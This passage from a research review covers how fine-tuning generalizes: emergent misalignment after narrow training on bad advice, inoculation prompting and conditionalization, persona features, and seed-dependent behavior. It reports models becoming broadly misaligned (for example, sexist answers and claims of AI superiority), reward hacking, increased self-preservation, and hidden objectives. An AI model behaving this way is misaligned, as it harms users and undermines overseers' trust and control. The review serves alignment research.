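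Awasthi and colleagues trained small models on two populations of inputs, A and B, then changed the labels on 32 examples from A and fine-tuned on those. Each population lay near its own six-dimensional subspace. When the subspaces shared no directions, the average squared change on B was 0.0026 in a linear model and 0.0062 in a small attention model. When they shared all six, it was 0.1555 in the linear model and 0.1493 in the attention model.

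Penalizing movement away from the pretrained weights did not prevent the spillover, and the toy model suggests why. The weights (0.2, 0.4) fit the training input with the smallest possible change, and any weights that also leave the answer to the financial question unchanged are farther from the starting weights.

In a further experiment, Awasthi and colleagues moved B away from A by enlarging B's inputs, and the spillover grew. They conclude that closeness in input space does not explain spillover. The result rules out ordinary distance as the explanation but not similarity of direction, since enlarging an input also enlarges its dot product with everything else. They did not test language models, and they say that confirming the account there would need a more detailed study.

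### General and narrow solutions

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison in language models between general solutions, which change the model's behavior everywhere, and narrow solutions, which change it only in the trained domain. The researchers asked why fine-tuning finds the general solution.

GPT-4o generated the training data. For each domain, such as medical advice, it listed subtopics, wrote harmless questions on each, and then wrote a correct and a subtly incorrect answer to every question. The incorrect answers formed the harmful dataset. Each model was tested on eight open-ended questions, with 400 responses per training run, and another language model rated the responses. All the models tested, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, became misaligned. Their answers included extreme sexism and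 claims that AI is superior to humans.

An earlier post on the same project, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, gives the details of the comparison. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. Adding good advice from other domains did not produce a model that gave bad advice only about medicine. The model still became generally misaligned when bad advice made up only a sixth of the data. When it made up a twelfth, the general misalignment disappeared, but the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

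The researchers obtained a narrow solution by adding a penalty to the loss for differences between the fine-tuned and original models' predictions on non-medical questions. The penalty was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. They computed it on both good and bad answers. The resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

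With a weaker penalty, some models appeared to have no general misalignment, but it emerged when the researchers scaled up the weights that fine-tuning had added. These models had learned the general solution in a suppressed form, so the absence of bad answers did not show that the solution was narrow.

### Measuring the preference

Soligo and colleagues compared three pairs of solutions, all at layer 24 of a 48-layer model. In the simplest pair, fine-tuning trained a single steering vector for each solution, a fixed list of numbers added to the activations. The other two pairs used LoRA adapters, small trainable matrices added to frozen weights, with ranks of 1 and 32. An adapter's rank limits how many independent directions it can use.

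The first measure was efficiency, meaning how low a solution brings the training loss for a given size. The researchers scaled each solution up and down and recomputed its loss on the bad medical advice. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger size to reach their best loss, which was still higher than the general solution's. Weight decay would add to the general solution's advantage because it penalizes size, which is separate from its effect on idle weights.

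For stability, they mixed each solution x with random noise y at right angles to it:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

At ε = 0.6, 80% of the original solution remains. The training loss rose faster for the narrow solution in all three pairs.

The third measure was how much each solution changed the model's predictions on pretraining data. For a given size, the general solution changed them more than the narrow one did. In a related comparison, the general solution's KL divergence from the original model was about twice as large, on both medical and general questions. The direction behind general misalignment therefore affects the model's output unusually strongly, as one would expect if the model had already learned to use it heavily in pretraining.

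When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training the narrow solutions on bad medical advice, both the steering vectors and the adapters reverted to the general solution. The narrow solution was therefore unstable without the penalty, even though the remaining data contained no examples of misbehavior outside medicine.

The toy model can drift in the same way. If it starts from the weights (1, 0), training on any remaining error in the medical question adds multiples of (1, 2) to the weights, which raises the financial score. With squared loss the error is already zero, so the weights don't change. Language models train with cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the training answers become more probable, so the gradient never quite reaches zero.

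### The cost of a condition

The narrow solution may have a higher loss for a reason that doesn't involve a special feature for misalignment. In the comments on the post, one of its authors suggested that a narrow solution needs an internal gate to detect medical questions, and that this gate sometimes misfires. Such failures raise the cross-entropy loss sharply, because the loss on an answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it.

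Suppose a general model assigns probability 0.6 to the bad answer on every medical question. Its average loss is 0.51. A narrow model assigns 0.7 on the 95% of questions where its gate works and 0.001 on the rest. Its average loss is higher, at 0.68, although it does better on nearly every question.

A commenter objected that language models recognize medical questions easily and could treat doubtful cases as medical. Another replied that the loss can rise even if the model never misclassifies a question. A model that is 95% sure a question falls in the bad-advice domain has to hedge, and multiplying the probability of the bad answer by 0.95 raises the loss by about 0.05. A model that gives bad advice on every question avoids this increase. If this is right, a model trained to give bad advice only on medical questions should be less confident in that advice on borderline questions, such as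 one about a pain in the jaw.

The gate explanation predicts a preference for unconditional behavior of any kind. It does not explain why that behavior extends to sexism and domination by AI, since a model could give bad advice on every topic without changing its other views. Some commenters attributed this to pretraining text, where characters who do one kind of harm often do others, so a single feature for a malicious character predicts the text well. Soligo and colleagues did no pretraining experiments that could test this.

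Another objection to the efficiency comparison is that the penalty added a second objective to the training of the narrow solution, so one would expect that solution to do worse on the training loss alone. The reversion experiment is less open to this criticism because it used the same loss for both kinds of solution, and the model could have settled on a better narrow solution nearby.

Limited capacity is another possible explanation. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* proposes that a constrained adapter lacks the capacity to learn the narrow rule, so it learns a broad change instead. In its experiments, misalignment peaked at intermediate adapter ranks, around 50, and fell at higher ones. But the overall misalignment rate was only about 2%, and two test questions produced most of the effect.

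### One feature or several?

If different harmful datasets strengthen the same feature, models fine-tuned on them should change in the same direction. Soligo and colleagues found this for several datasets. For each misaligned model, they subtracted its average activations on its good answers from its average activations on its bad ones. Vectors from models fine-tuned on different data had cosine similarities above 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Removing one model's vector also realigned models fine-tuned on other datasets. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports a similar convergence in the weight changes.

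Wang et al. (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reached a compatible result by another method. They compared models before and after fine-tuning using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into more interpretable features. A "toxic persona" feature controlled misalignment most strongly, and its activity could predict whether a model would be misaligned.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues argue that the agreement arises partly because the datasets are similar. The medical, financial and sports data all consist of people asking for advice. In the model Olmo-3.1-32B, the vectors for medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for medical advice and insecure code.

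They then removed vectors from the model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, which had a misalignment rate of 4.5%. Removing its own vector reduced the rate to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code vector raised it to 15.3%. This would not happen if every such model shared a single feature for misalignment.

Li and colleagues also changed the format of datasets while keeping their content. They turned bad medical advice into functions that return the same advice, and insecure code into recommendations on how to write code. Misalignment fell in every case, by 52.5% on average. Since the format of the requests matters this much, the features that fine-tuning strengthens must include some that concern format as well as harm. Most of the spillover in the toy model likewise came through the advice feature.

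Even response length can affect the outcome. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately, but much of this effect came from a difference in length between the good and bad answers. When the lengths matched, models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

### Behavior carried by shared tokens

Some parts of the input are the same in every conversation. A chat system wraps each question in a template that marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, and often places a fixed system prompt before it. According to the Piggyback Hypothesis, which Zhao and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2026, fine-tuning can attach a behavior to these shared tokens. The model can then show that behavior on questions from unrelated domains, because the same tokens accompany them.

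To show this in the toy model, suppose a third feature represents the template and has an activity of 2 on every input. The medical question becomes (1, 2, 2) and the poem request becomes (0, 0, 2). Their dot product is now 4 instead of zero, so after training the poem request receives 4/9, or 44%, of the trained change.

*KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) provides independent evidence. A transformer stores two vectors, a key and a value, for each token it has processed, and later tokens draw on this KV cache through attention. Loos and Eberle copied the cache from a fine-tuned model into the original model, and vice versa, for 12 behaviors in each of three models with up to 8 billion parameters.

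Many behaviors moved with the cache. For example, an original model answered in German when given the cache of a model fine-tuned to do so. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice produced a misalignment rate of 7.2%. The original model's rate was zero, but it rose to 4.8% when all the cached keys and values came from the fine-tuned model. Giving the fine-tuned model the original's cache mostly removed such behaviors. Skills such as extracting structured records usually did not transfer, so they depended on the changed weights while the model wrote its answer.

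When Loos and Eberle copied the cache one token at a time, the output shifted abruptly at a few positions in the system prompt and the chat template. For misalignment, the last token before the answer had a large effect. These positions held the same tokens in every training example. The pattern may be weaker in other setups, because models they trained with higher learning rates, or by updating all the weights, relied less on the cache.

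*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related division. Behaviors that spread widely depended more on the tokens that introduce the assistant's turn, while behaviors tied to a fixed training prompt depended more on that prompt.

The hypothesis suggests reducing spillover by constraining how fine-tuning changes the model's processing of the shared tokens. In the toy model, this means holding the template's weight at zero. The poem request then gets no spillover, but the financial question still gets 80% of the trained change through the advice feature, because a constraint on the shared tokens can block only the spillover that travels through them.

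### What the view predicts in advance

According to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment. The idea that networks reuse features was already familiar, but it did not specify which feature fine-tuning would strengthen. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice could strengthen a feature for malice, incompetence or medicine. If the models had then given bad advice only about medicine, the same view could have explained that by a strengthened medical feature.

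The measures of efficiency and stability do not solve this problem, because they compare solutions that researchers have already trained. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate the measures for prediction and that the measures lack a strong theoretical basis.

Li and colleagues came closer to predicting behavior in advance. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the original model's activations on the training data and on 822 test prompts, and measured how far the direction of each prompt's activations was from the average direction for the training data. After fine-tuning, the prompts closest to that average drew the most harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance rose. For the original models, the correlation was close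 to zero, at −0.07.

This figure overstates how well one could predict the answer to a single prompt. Li and colleagues correlated averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation, although many other layers gave similar results. Distance also barely predicted the effect of adding random tokens to the end of a question, which could shift the harmfulness score by more than 50 points out of 100. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's own scores did better, but those scores are available only after fine-tuning.

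Predicting which traits will change is harder still. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, fine-tuned three models to show each of 24 traits, such as cooperation or narcissism, and measured the effect on the other 23. Some results would have been hard to guess. Training for cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and training a model to claim sentience increased its self-preservation.

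The researchers asked Claude Opus 5.5 to forecast these effects from an assigned theory, without seeing any results. Under one theory, traits are directions in activation space and affect each other in proportion to their alignment. Rank correlations with the measured effects ranged from 0.21 to 0.35, and no theory produced forecasts that were clearly better than those made without one. Claude read descriptions of the traits and did not measure the directions, so this tests how well a forecaster can reason from the theory.

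Other results in the study count more directly against a simple picture of directions. In an earlier version of the experiment, Hunter and colleagues did measure how fine-tuning for each trait moved a model's activations. Traits with opposite effects on behavior did not move the activations in opposite directions. Spillover was also far from symmetric. Training for honesty and humility reduced narcissism, but training for narcissism left honesty and humility almost unchanged. Across all pairs of traits, the effect of training the first on the second had a correlation of only 0.18 with the reverse effect, though this rose to 0.56 when the researchers used reinforcement learning. In the toy model, the two effects can differ somewhat in size, since fitting the financial question would change the medical score by 100% of the trained amount instead of 80%, but one effect cannot be zero unless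 the other is too.

The best predictor of spillover in one model was the spillover in the other two after the same fine-tuning, which required no theory of features and gave a correlation of 0.71. Instructing a model to show a trait, without any training, gave 0.58. Predicting the average effect of fine-tuning for the other traits also gave 0.58, even though it ignored the trait in question. In Qwen3.5-9B, this average effect pointed strongly toward the base model, the version before its developers trained it to act as an assistant. Part of the spillover may therefore come from fine-tuning weakening what earlier training had added, whatever features the new data strengthen.

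## Does trained behavior spread to absent contexts or stay tied to the training context?

In emergent misalignment and OpenAI's goblins, behavior spread far beyond the context in which a model learned it. In other fine-tuning experiments, every training example included a certain sentence. When researchers removed it, creating a condition absent from training, the trained behavior instead weakened and sometimes disappeared.

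### Conditionalization

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, use the term conditionalization for trained behavior that stays tied to the training context. A trait is conditionalized to a pattern if the fine-tuned model shows the trait substantially more when the prompt contains the pattern than across a diverse set of prompts without it. The pattern can be a system prompt, a repeated phrase or a formatting token.

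The effect complicates the evidence for inoculation prompting, which two teams proposed in 2025 in papers with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues; Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues). The method is for training data that teach an unwanted trait along with a wanted one. During fine-tuning, the developer adds a prompt that requests the unwanted trait, such as "You always speak in Spanish." When the developer removes the prompt at test time, the model shows much less of the trait. The proposed explanation is that the prompt already elicits the trait, so training changes the model's general behavior less. But if behavior trained under any fixed prompt becomes tied to that prompt, part of the reduction does not depend on what the prompt requests.

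An extension of the toy model from the fourth view separates the two effects. Suppose every request activates a shared feature with an activity of 1, and the training prompt activates its own feature with an activity of p. Before fine-tuning, the prompt alone already produces a share s of the trait. Training must supply the remaining 1 − s, and gradient descent divides it between the shared feature and the prompt's feature in the ratio 1 to p². If N unrelated prompts take turns, each prompt's feature receives only 1/N of the updates. The share of the trait that appears without any prompt is then

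(1 − s) × N/(N + p²)

The first factor is inoculation, which affects only traits the prompt elicits. The second is conditionalization, which affects every trait in the data. With p = 2, and a prompt that already produces 90% of the unwanted trait and none of the wanted one, the formula gives:

| Prompt during training | Wanted trait without the prompt | Unwanted trait without the prompt |
|---|---|---|
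| None | 100% | 100% |
| One irrelevant sentence | 20% | 20% |
| One inoculation prompt | 20% | 2% |
| 1,000 versions of the inoculation prompt | almost 100% | 10% |

Real rephrasings of a prompt share most of their meaning, so 1,000 of them would act like a smaller number of unrelated prompts.

### Seven setups

Riché and Warncke replicated and extended seven setups from the two papers. Their trait distillation results were the closest to the toy table. In these experiments, they fine-tuned models on about 10,000 responses that combined two traits, such as French and playfulness. Fixed irrelevant prompts partly or fully suppressed some of the traits. A single inoculation prompt suppressed both the wanted and the unwanted trait. Thousands of rephrasings of that prompt restored most of the wanted trait and raised the unwanted one only slightly.

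The table gives the researchers' own ratings of how strongly each setup showed three effects.

| Setup | Fixed irrelevant prompts suppress traits | Rephrasing restores traits | Unwanted trait is near its maximum when training and test prompts match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait distillation | Strong | Strong | Only when tests use no prefix |
| Spanish and capitals, on arithmetic problems | No | Strong | Mostly no |
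| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
| Reward hacking | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
| Basic Python problems | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Persuasive but toxic Reddit replies | Moderate | Inconclusive | Weak |

In the medical, code and reward-hacking setups, the unwanted trait was emergent misalignment, and rephrasing removed most or all of the protection against it. Small differences between training and test prompts also affected misalignment. Some models were trained with Qwen's default system prompt, which gives the model's name and calls it a helpful assistant. When tested with "You are a helpful assistant", these models showed substantially less misalignment than models trained with that prompt. The two prompts mean nearly the same thing, so a researcher who swaps them could mistake the effect of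 a changed context for a successful defense.

The arithmetic setup contradicts the general pattern. The training data were solutions to school mathematics problems, written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the tests used general chat questions. Irrelevant prompts made both traits generalize better to these questions, which Riché and Warncke call surprising. On held-out arithmetic problems, the prompts made no difference because both traits were already close to their maximum. The toy model predicts a loss in this setup too, so the improvement on chat questions counts against it.

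Each point in the study's plots comes from one random seed, and the models were weaker than those in the original work. Paired traits were often correlated, and the tests for emergent misalignment differed from the original ones. Some inoculation prompts requested exactly what the training data contained. The loss then had little room to fall, so the model learned almost nothing, which can look like successful inoculation. Riché and Warncke conclude that conditionalization explains part of the published effect, but they cannot say how much. They still think that when inoculation prompting works well, it mainly involves genuine inoculation.

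### Which of the original results survive

The results that hold up best depend on what the prompt means. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code under several fixed prompts. A prompt that described subtle errors in the code greatly reduced emergent misalignment. A placebo with similar wording but no mention of errors did not, and neither did a meaningless trigger string. If a prompt worked only because it stayed the same throughout training, all three should have reduced misalignment.

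Another of their experiments changes a prompt's meaning without changing its words. They first taught a Qwen model to answer in Spanish under the prompt "You are Bob." They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals, with the same prompt on every example. After the first stage, "You are Bob" reduced the model's general learning of Spanish about as much as an explicit request for Spanish did. A matching prompt for capitals, "You are Alice", was less effective.

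Wichers and colleagues ran at least five seeds in most experiments and used unrelated instructions, such as "Do not write any code in C#", as controls. These controls did much worse than inoculation prompts in all four settings. The more strongly a prompt elicited the unwanted behavior before training, the better it worked as an inoculation, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. This rule failed for one model that did not follow the prompts in the first place. Conditionalization alone would not produce such a correlation, unless the prompts that elicit the behavior most strongly are also the ones a model represents most strongly.

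The claim that inoculation spares the wanted trait is less secure. Tan and colleagues found that inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish impaired its learning to write in capitals, but they did not see this in Qwen2.5-7B. One of their demonstrations also cannot distinguish the two effects. Half the training answers were in Spanish, with a prompt requesting Spanish, and half were in French, with no prompt. Without a prompt, the model answered in French. Any marker on the Spanish half could have produced this result, because the training data already paired the absence of a prompt with French. The title of the ICLR 2026 version of *Inoculation Prompting* uses the weaker wording "can reduce trait expression" where the original used "suppress".

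In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) retested irrelevant prompts and found almost no effect. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on malicious answers and scored how malicious its later answers were. Models trained with random sentences kept 97% of the score of a model trained without any defense, and models trained with neutral instructions kept 95%. But when they also changed the system prompt between training and testing, the trait weakened further, including after training with several irrelevant prompts. They think this reconciles their results with those of Riché and Warncke. Removing a sentence may matter little while the rest of the context still matches.

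Their results on varied prompts agree with Riché and Warncke's. With training data that taught sycophancy, the average score was 94.1 without a defense, 5.6 with a single inoculation prompt and 41.1 when training alternated among three prompts. In the toy model, going from one prompt to three can raise the remaining trait at most threefold. The increase here was about sevenfold, which suggests that varying the prompts also weakens inoculation itself, a possibility Riché and Warncke had raised. A single prompt also blocked a harmless trait, writing in capitals, when the training data combined it with malice.

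Inoculation can work without a prompt. *Inoculation Adapters Improve Upon Inoculation Prompting* replaces the prompt with a small set of added weights, which the developer trains on the unwanted trait and discards after fine-tuning. Across nine setups, this method gave the best trade-offs between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one, though the confidence intervals were wide. A model tying the unwanted trait to a prompt's words cannot explain this result, although removing the added weights also changes the conditions under which the model learned.

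### Constant and varied context

A feature of the context can relate to the trained behavior in three ways. If the feature is constant throughout training, as with the frozen bit, the data don't determine its effect. If it varies while the behavior stays the same, as with thousands of rephrasings, a rule that produces the behavior for only one version of the feature doesn't fit all the data. If the feature and the behavior vary together, the data support a rule that makes the behavior depend on the feature.

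In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o models on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. The models gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate for that mixture was 25.0%. These answers included the same broad misbehavior that models show after training on insecure code alone, but here it depended on the context.

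The harmless examples covered ordinary chat but not chat questions inside a code template. On those questions, the model partly followed the code examples, and a test on ordinary questions would have missed this.

In the standard method, every example carries the inoculation prompt, so the data do not determine which other prompts should bring out the unwanted trait. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) varies the prompts, using the inoculation prompt only for examples that contain the unwanted trait. Clean examples carry neutral prompts, unrelated statements or negated versions of the inoculation prompt. According to the paper, this narrows the range of prompts that trigger the unwanted trait and preserves the wanted one.

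A behavior trained under a single fixed prompt can still spread to other prompts. In the persona hierarchy experiments, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned 120 models, one for each combination of two base models, four behaviors and 15 system prompts, keeping each model's prompt fixed throughout training. They measured narrowness as the rate of the behavior under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. For reward hacking learned under "You are a helpful assistant", narrowness was close to zero in both base models. For goblin mentions learned under a "Playful Mentor" prompt, it was 61.9 percentage points.

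### How the model represents the context

Zhao and colleagues attribute this variation to how far the training prompt moves the model from its default persona, the assistant it portrays without special instructions. Before fine-tuning, they compared the model's average activations under each prompt with those under its default template. Narrowness tended to increase with the distance between them, with average correlations of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. The toy model gives the same ordering because a larger p leaves less of the behavior in the shared feature.

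Zhao and colleagues also changed the distance experimentally. They first trained a model to respond to web text under the Playful Mentor prompt as it would under its default template, then taught it the target behaviors under that prompt. Narrowness fell from 18.5 points to about zero for reward hacking and from 26.0 to 5.6 for sycophancy, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblin mentions. This is better evidence than the correlation, but the first stage also taught the model to disregard the prompt, so it changed more than the distance between activations. They treat distance as a guide to which prompts give narrower results, not as an estimate of how far a behavior will spread.

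Representation also affects which new prompts trigger behavior learned in the training context. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that included answers fitting Hitler's biography, under the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models rarely or never identified as Hitler without a system prompt, but did so almost every time with the inoculation prompt. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back at substantial rates. For models trained with a different inoculation prompt, only wording very similar to that prompt brought it back.

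*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports a finding that may explain such cases. Prompts were more likely to restore the suppressed behavior when they put the model in an internal state close to its state in training. Similarity of internal states predicted this effect better than similarity of wording or meaning did. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviors in Qwen2.5 models.

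A prompt's content can also make a behavior spread further. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), models trained to admit factual errors also revealed hidden objectives when asked. A fixed training prompt that told the model to admit factual errors reduced this spread, in some tasks to zero, while one that described a character of uncompromising honesty increased it. The second prompt may have linked the training examples to a broader feature for honesty. Neither the constancy of a prompt nor its distance from the default explains these opposite effects.

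### Dataset size, learning rate and the source of the data

The evidence on how the amount of training affects this spread is mixed. In trait distillation, Riché and Warncke found that suppression from mismatched prompts grew with dataset size, but they saw no clear trend in the arithmetic setup. Wichers and colleagues report preliminary signs that inoculation weakens with more training steps in two settings. They suggest that long training overrides the model's initial understanding of the prompt. If both trends hold, longer training could make a behavior more dependent on context in general but less dependent on the prompt's meaning.

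Riché and Warncke also varied the learning rate, but their main conclusions do not depend on it. Loos and Eberle found that higher learning rates reduced reliance on shared tokens, so the learning rate could plausibly affect how far behavior spreads, though they did not test this.

The spread may also depend on how much the training responses differ from what the model would already produce. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on deliberately false trivia answers under an inoculation prompt. When another model had written the answers, GPT-4.1 later gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time under the same prompt. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself under that prompt, the rate was 11.6%, and it gave no misaligned answers under related harmless prompts. The benefit of self-written answers was not consistent across models.

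### An experiment that would separate the explanations

None of these studies independently varies how constant a prompt is across training examples, how strongly the model represents it, and what it already means to the model. Researchers could do this with invented names like those Tan and colleagues used. They could train copies of one model on answers that combine two unrelated traits, such as being in Spanish and in capital letters, with "You are Bob" on every example. In the first copy, the name Bob would have no prior meaning. Earlier training would have linked it to Spanish in the second copy and to something irrelevant, such as rhyming, in the third. The third copy would represent the name strongly without associating it with either trait.

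For each copy, the researchers would compare one fixed name with ten and with a thousand, at several dataset sizes and learning rates and with at least five seeds. Before training, they would measure how far each prompt was from the default. They would compare models only once they showed the traits equally often under the training prompt, because otherwise a prompt that prevented learning would look like a successful inoculation. They would test the models with the training prompt, with new names, and with no name.

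If a fixed pattern is enough to tie behavior to its context, both traits should weaken in all three copies when the name is removed, and recover as the number of names grows. If strong representation is also necessary, the copy in which Bob has no meaning should lose little of either trait. Genuine inoculation would further reduce Spanish, but not capitals, in the copy that had linked Bob to Spanish. Running the same comparison on arithmetic problems and on general chat would test whether the training material explains why irrelevant prompts helped behavior spread in only one setup.

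## How much is left to chance, and how little data removes the ambiguity

A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Researchers can train one architecture on the same data with many seeds, then compare how the networks behave under an unseen condition. If a preference for simple functions or a default extrapolation determines the behavior, the networks should all behave alike. They could instead split between a few rules, or differ in ways that follow no recognizable rule. There is evidence for all three outcomes, sometimes within a single set of networks.

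### Equal scores, different behavior

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new data similar to the training data. They distinguish this from the problem of training data in which a misleading shortcut works well. Such a shortcut should cause the same fault in every run, whereas the faults caused by underspecification can change with the random seed.

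Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average duration of an infection, D. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days and when β = 0.7 per day and D = 2 days, but the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 5%. The pair that gradient descent finds depends on the starting value of D, much as b − w_1 kept its starting value in the linear example.

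The researchers then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their seeds.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Familiar objects in unusual settings | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

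A network's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on the corrupted ones. The small spread in the last row understates how much the networks differ, because two networks can have the same accuracy and still give different answers. On average, pairs of networks disagreed on 51% of the images with unusual settings, compared with 25% of ordinary images of the same kinds of object.

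An earlier experiment on language found larger differences. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early transformer, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small output layer. On ordinary test sentences, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

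The diagnostic test used pairs of sentences that share their words but differ in meaning. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. Across the 100 networks, accuracy on these subject-object swaps ranged from 0% to 66%. But all of them failed on passive sentences, where none scored above 4%. When given "the student was stopped by the doctor", they nearly always accepted that the student stopped the doctor.

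D'Amour and colleagues extended this experiment to the pretraining seed. They pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. On many diagnostic tests, models from the same pretraining run resembled one another. In a pronoun task, all 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but their reliance on gender stereotypes about professions varied considerably and clustered by pretraining run. This is consistent with the view that fine-tuning reuses existing features. Chance differences in pretraining can systematically affect every model fine-tuned from the same run.

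### Color, shape and color channels

The preferences of reinforcement learning agents also vary with the random seed. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents usually chose the gem, which suggested that they had learned the goal's color rather than its shape.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of this maze and tested them in more than 10 million episodes. In each of the main comparisons, 100 agents differed only in their seeds. Most preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents chose the line and others still chose the gem. They generally navigated as well as before, so they differed in what they pursued rather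 than in ability.

This happens partly because of how the agents receive images. Each image arrives as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light. A yellow object appears in both the red and green grids, so an agent can find the yellow line using either one and earn the same reward. If it relies on the red grid, it detects the yellow gem but not a green line. If it relies on the green grid, it detects both objects, and the line also has the shape it was trained to reach. An apparent preference for color or shape can therefore come from an arbitrary choice of grid.

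To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green one. The agents split about evenly, and many had no strong preference. Preferences between these lines accounted for 56% of the variation in the agents' choices between the yellow gem and the red line. The choice of grid therefore has a major influence but doesn't fully explain the behavior. One agent, for example, preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem.

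Some behaviors were very rare. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, which appears in all three grids, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. If one run in 512 produces that behavior, a developer who trains ten agents has about a 2% chance of seeing it.

In the mazes that Brown and Young used, shape usually influenced preferences more than color did, so the dominant feature depends on the setup. They could also predict an agent's preferences from its training history. In their model, which is much like the toy model of feature reuse, training on one object raises the value of another according to a dot product of the two objects' features, weighted so that some features can count more than others. The model used the same 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. When fitted only to agents with one training stage, it also predicted the preferences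 of agents with two.

The researchers trained each of those agents with only one random seed. The results establish a regular relationship between training history and preferences, but they don't show how much an agent's preferences would change if it were retrained with a different seed.

### A choice between a few rules

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) produced all three outcomes by changing the training data. They trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. In English, this means moving the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, so "The dog that can bark will run" becomes "Will the dog that can bark run?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary, giving "Can the dog that bark will run?" The two rules gave the same answer for every question the networks trained on.

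The networks' second task was to copy statements unchanged. Some of these statements had a clause in the middle, like the one about the dog, and others had clauses only at the end. For each version of the data, the researchers trained networks with 50 seeds, and all reached 100% accuracy on familiar kinds of questions.

All 50 networks failed to learn the correct rule when none of the copied statements had a clause in the middle, but the networks strongly favored that rule when every copied statement had one. Data from a related task therefore influenced which rule the networks learned, although no training question distinguished between the two.

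Mixed data left more to chance. When 10% of the copied statements had clauses only at the end, for instance, some runs settled on one rule or the other, with 0% or 100% accuracy on the test questions. Other runs kept moving between the rules, even though their accuracy on familiar questions stayed stable. The result also depended on how many sentence structures the data contained. With fewer than five, networks applied the correct rule only to structures they had seen. With 5 to 20, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, it reliably produced the correct rule.

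Random seeds may matter most when a rule is barely learnable. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) tested generative models on parity rules over groups of bits. Runs with different seeds learned the rule for groups of four at nearly the same time, but for groups of six, only one of three diffusion transformer runs learned it, even with 65,536 training examples.

When some training runs succeed and others fail, their average score may not describe any of them. If half the networks score 0% and half score 100%, the average is 50%. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports this split in transformers tested on addition problems longer than those in training. Larger models succeeded more often, so the average rose gradually with size, while the most common score jumped.

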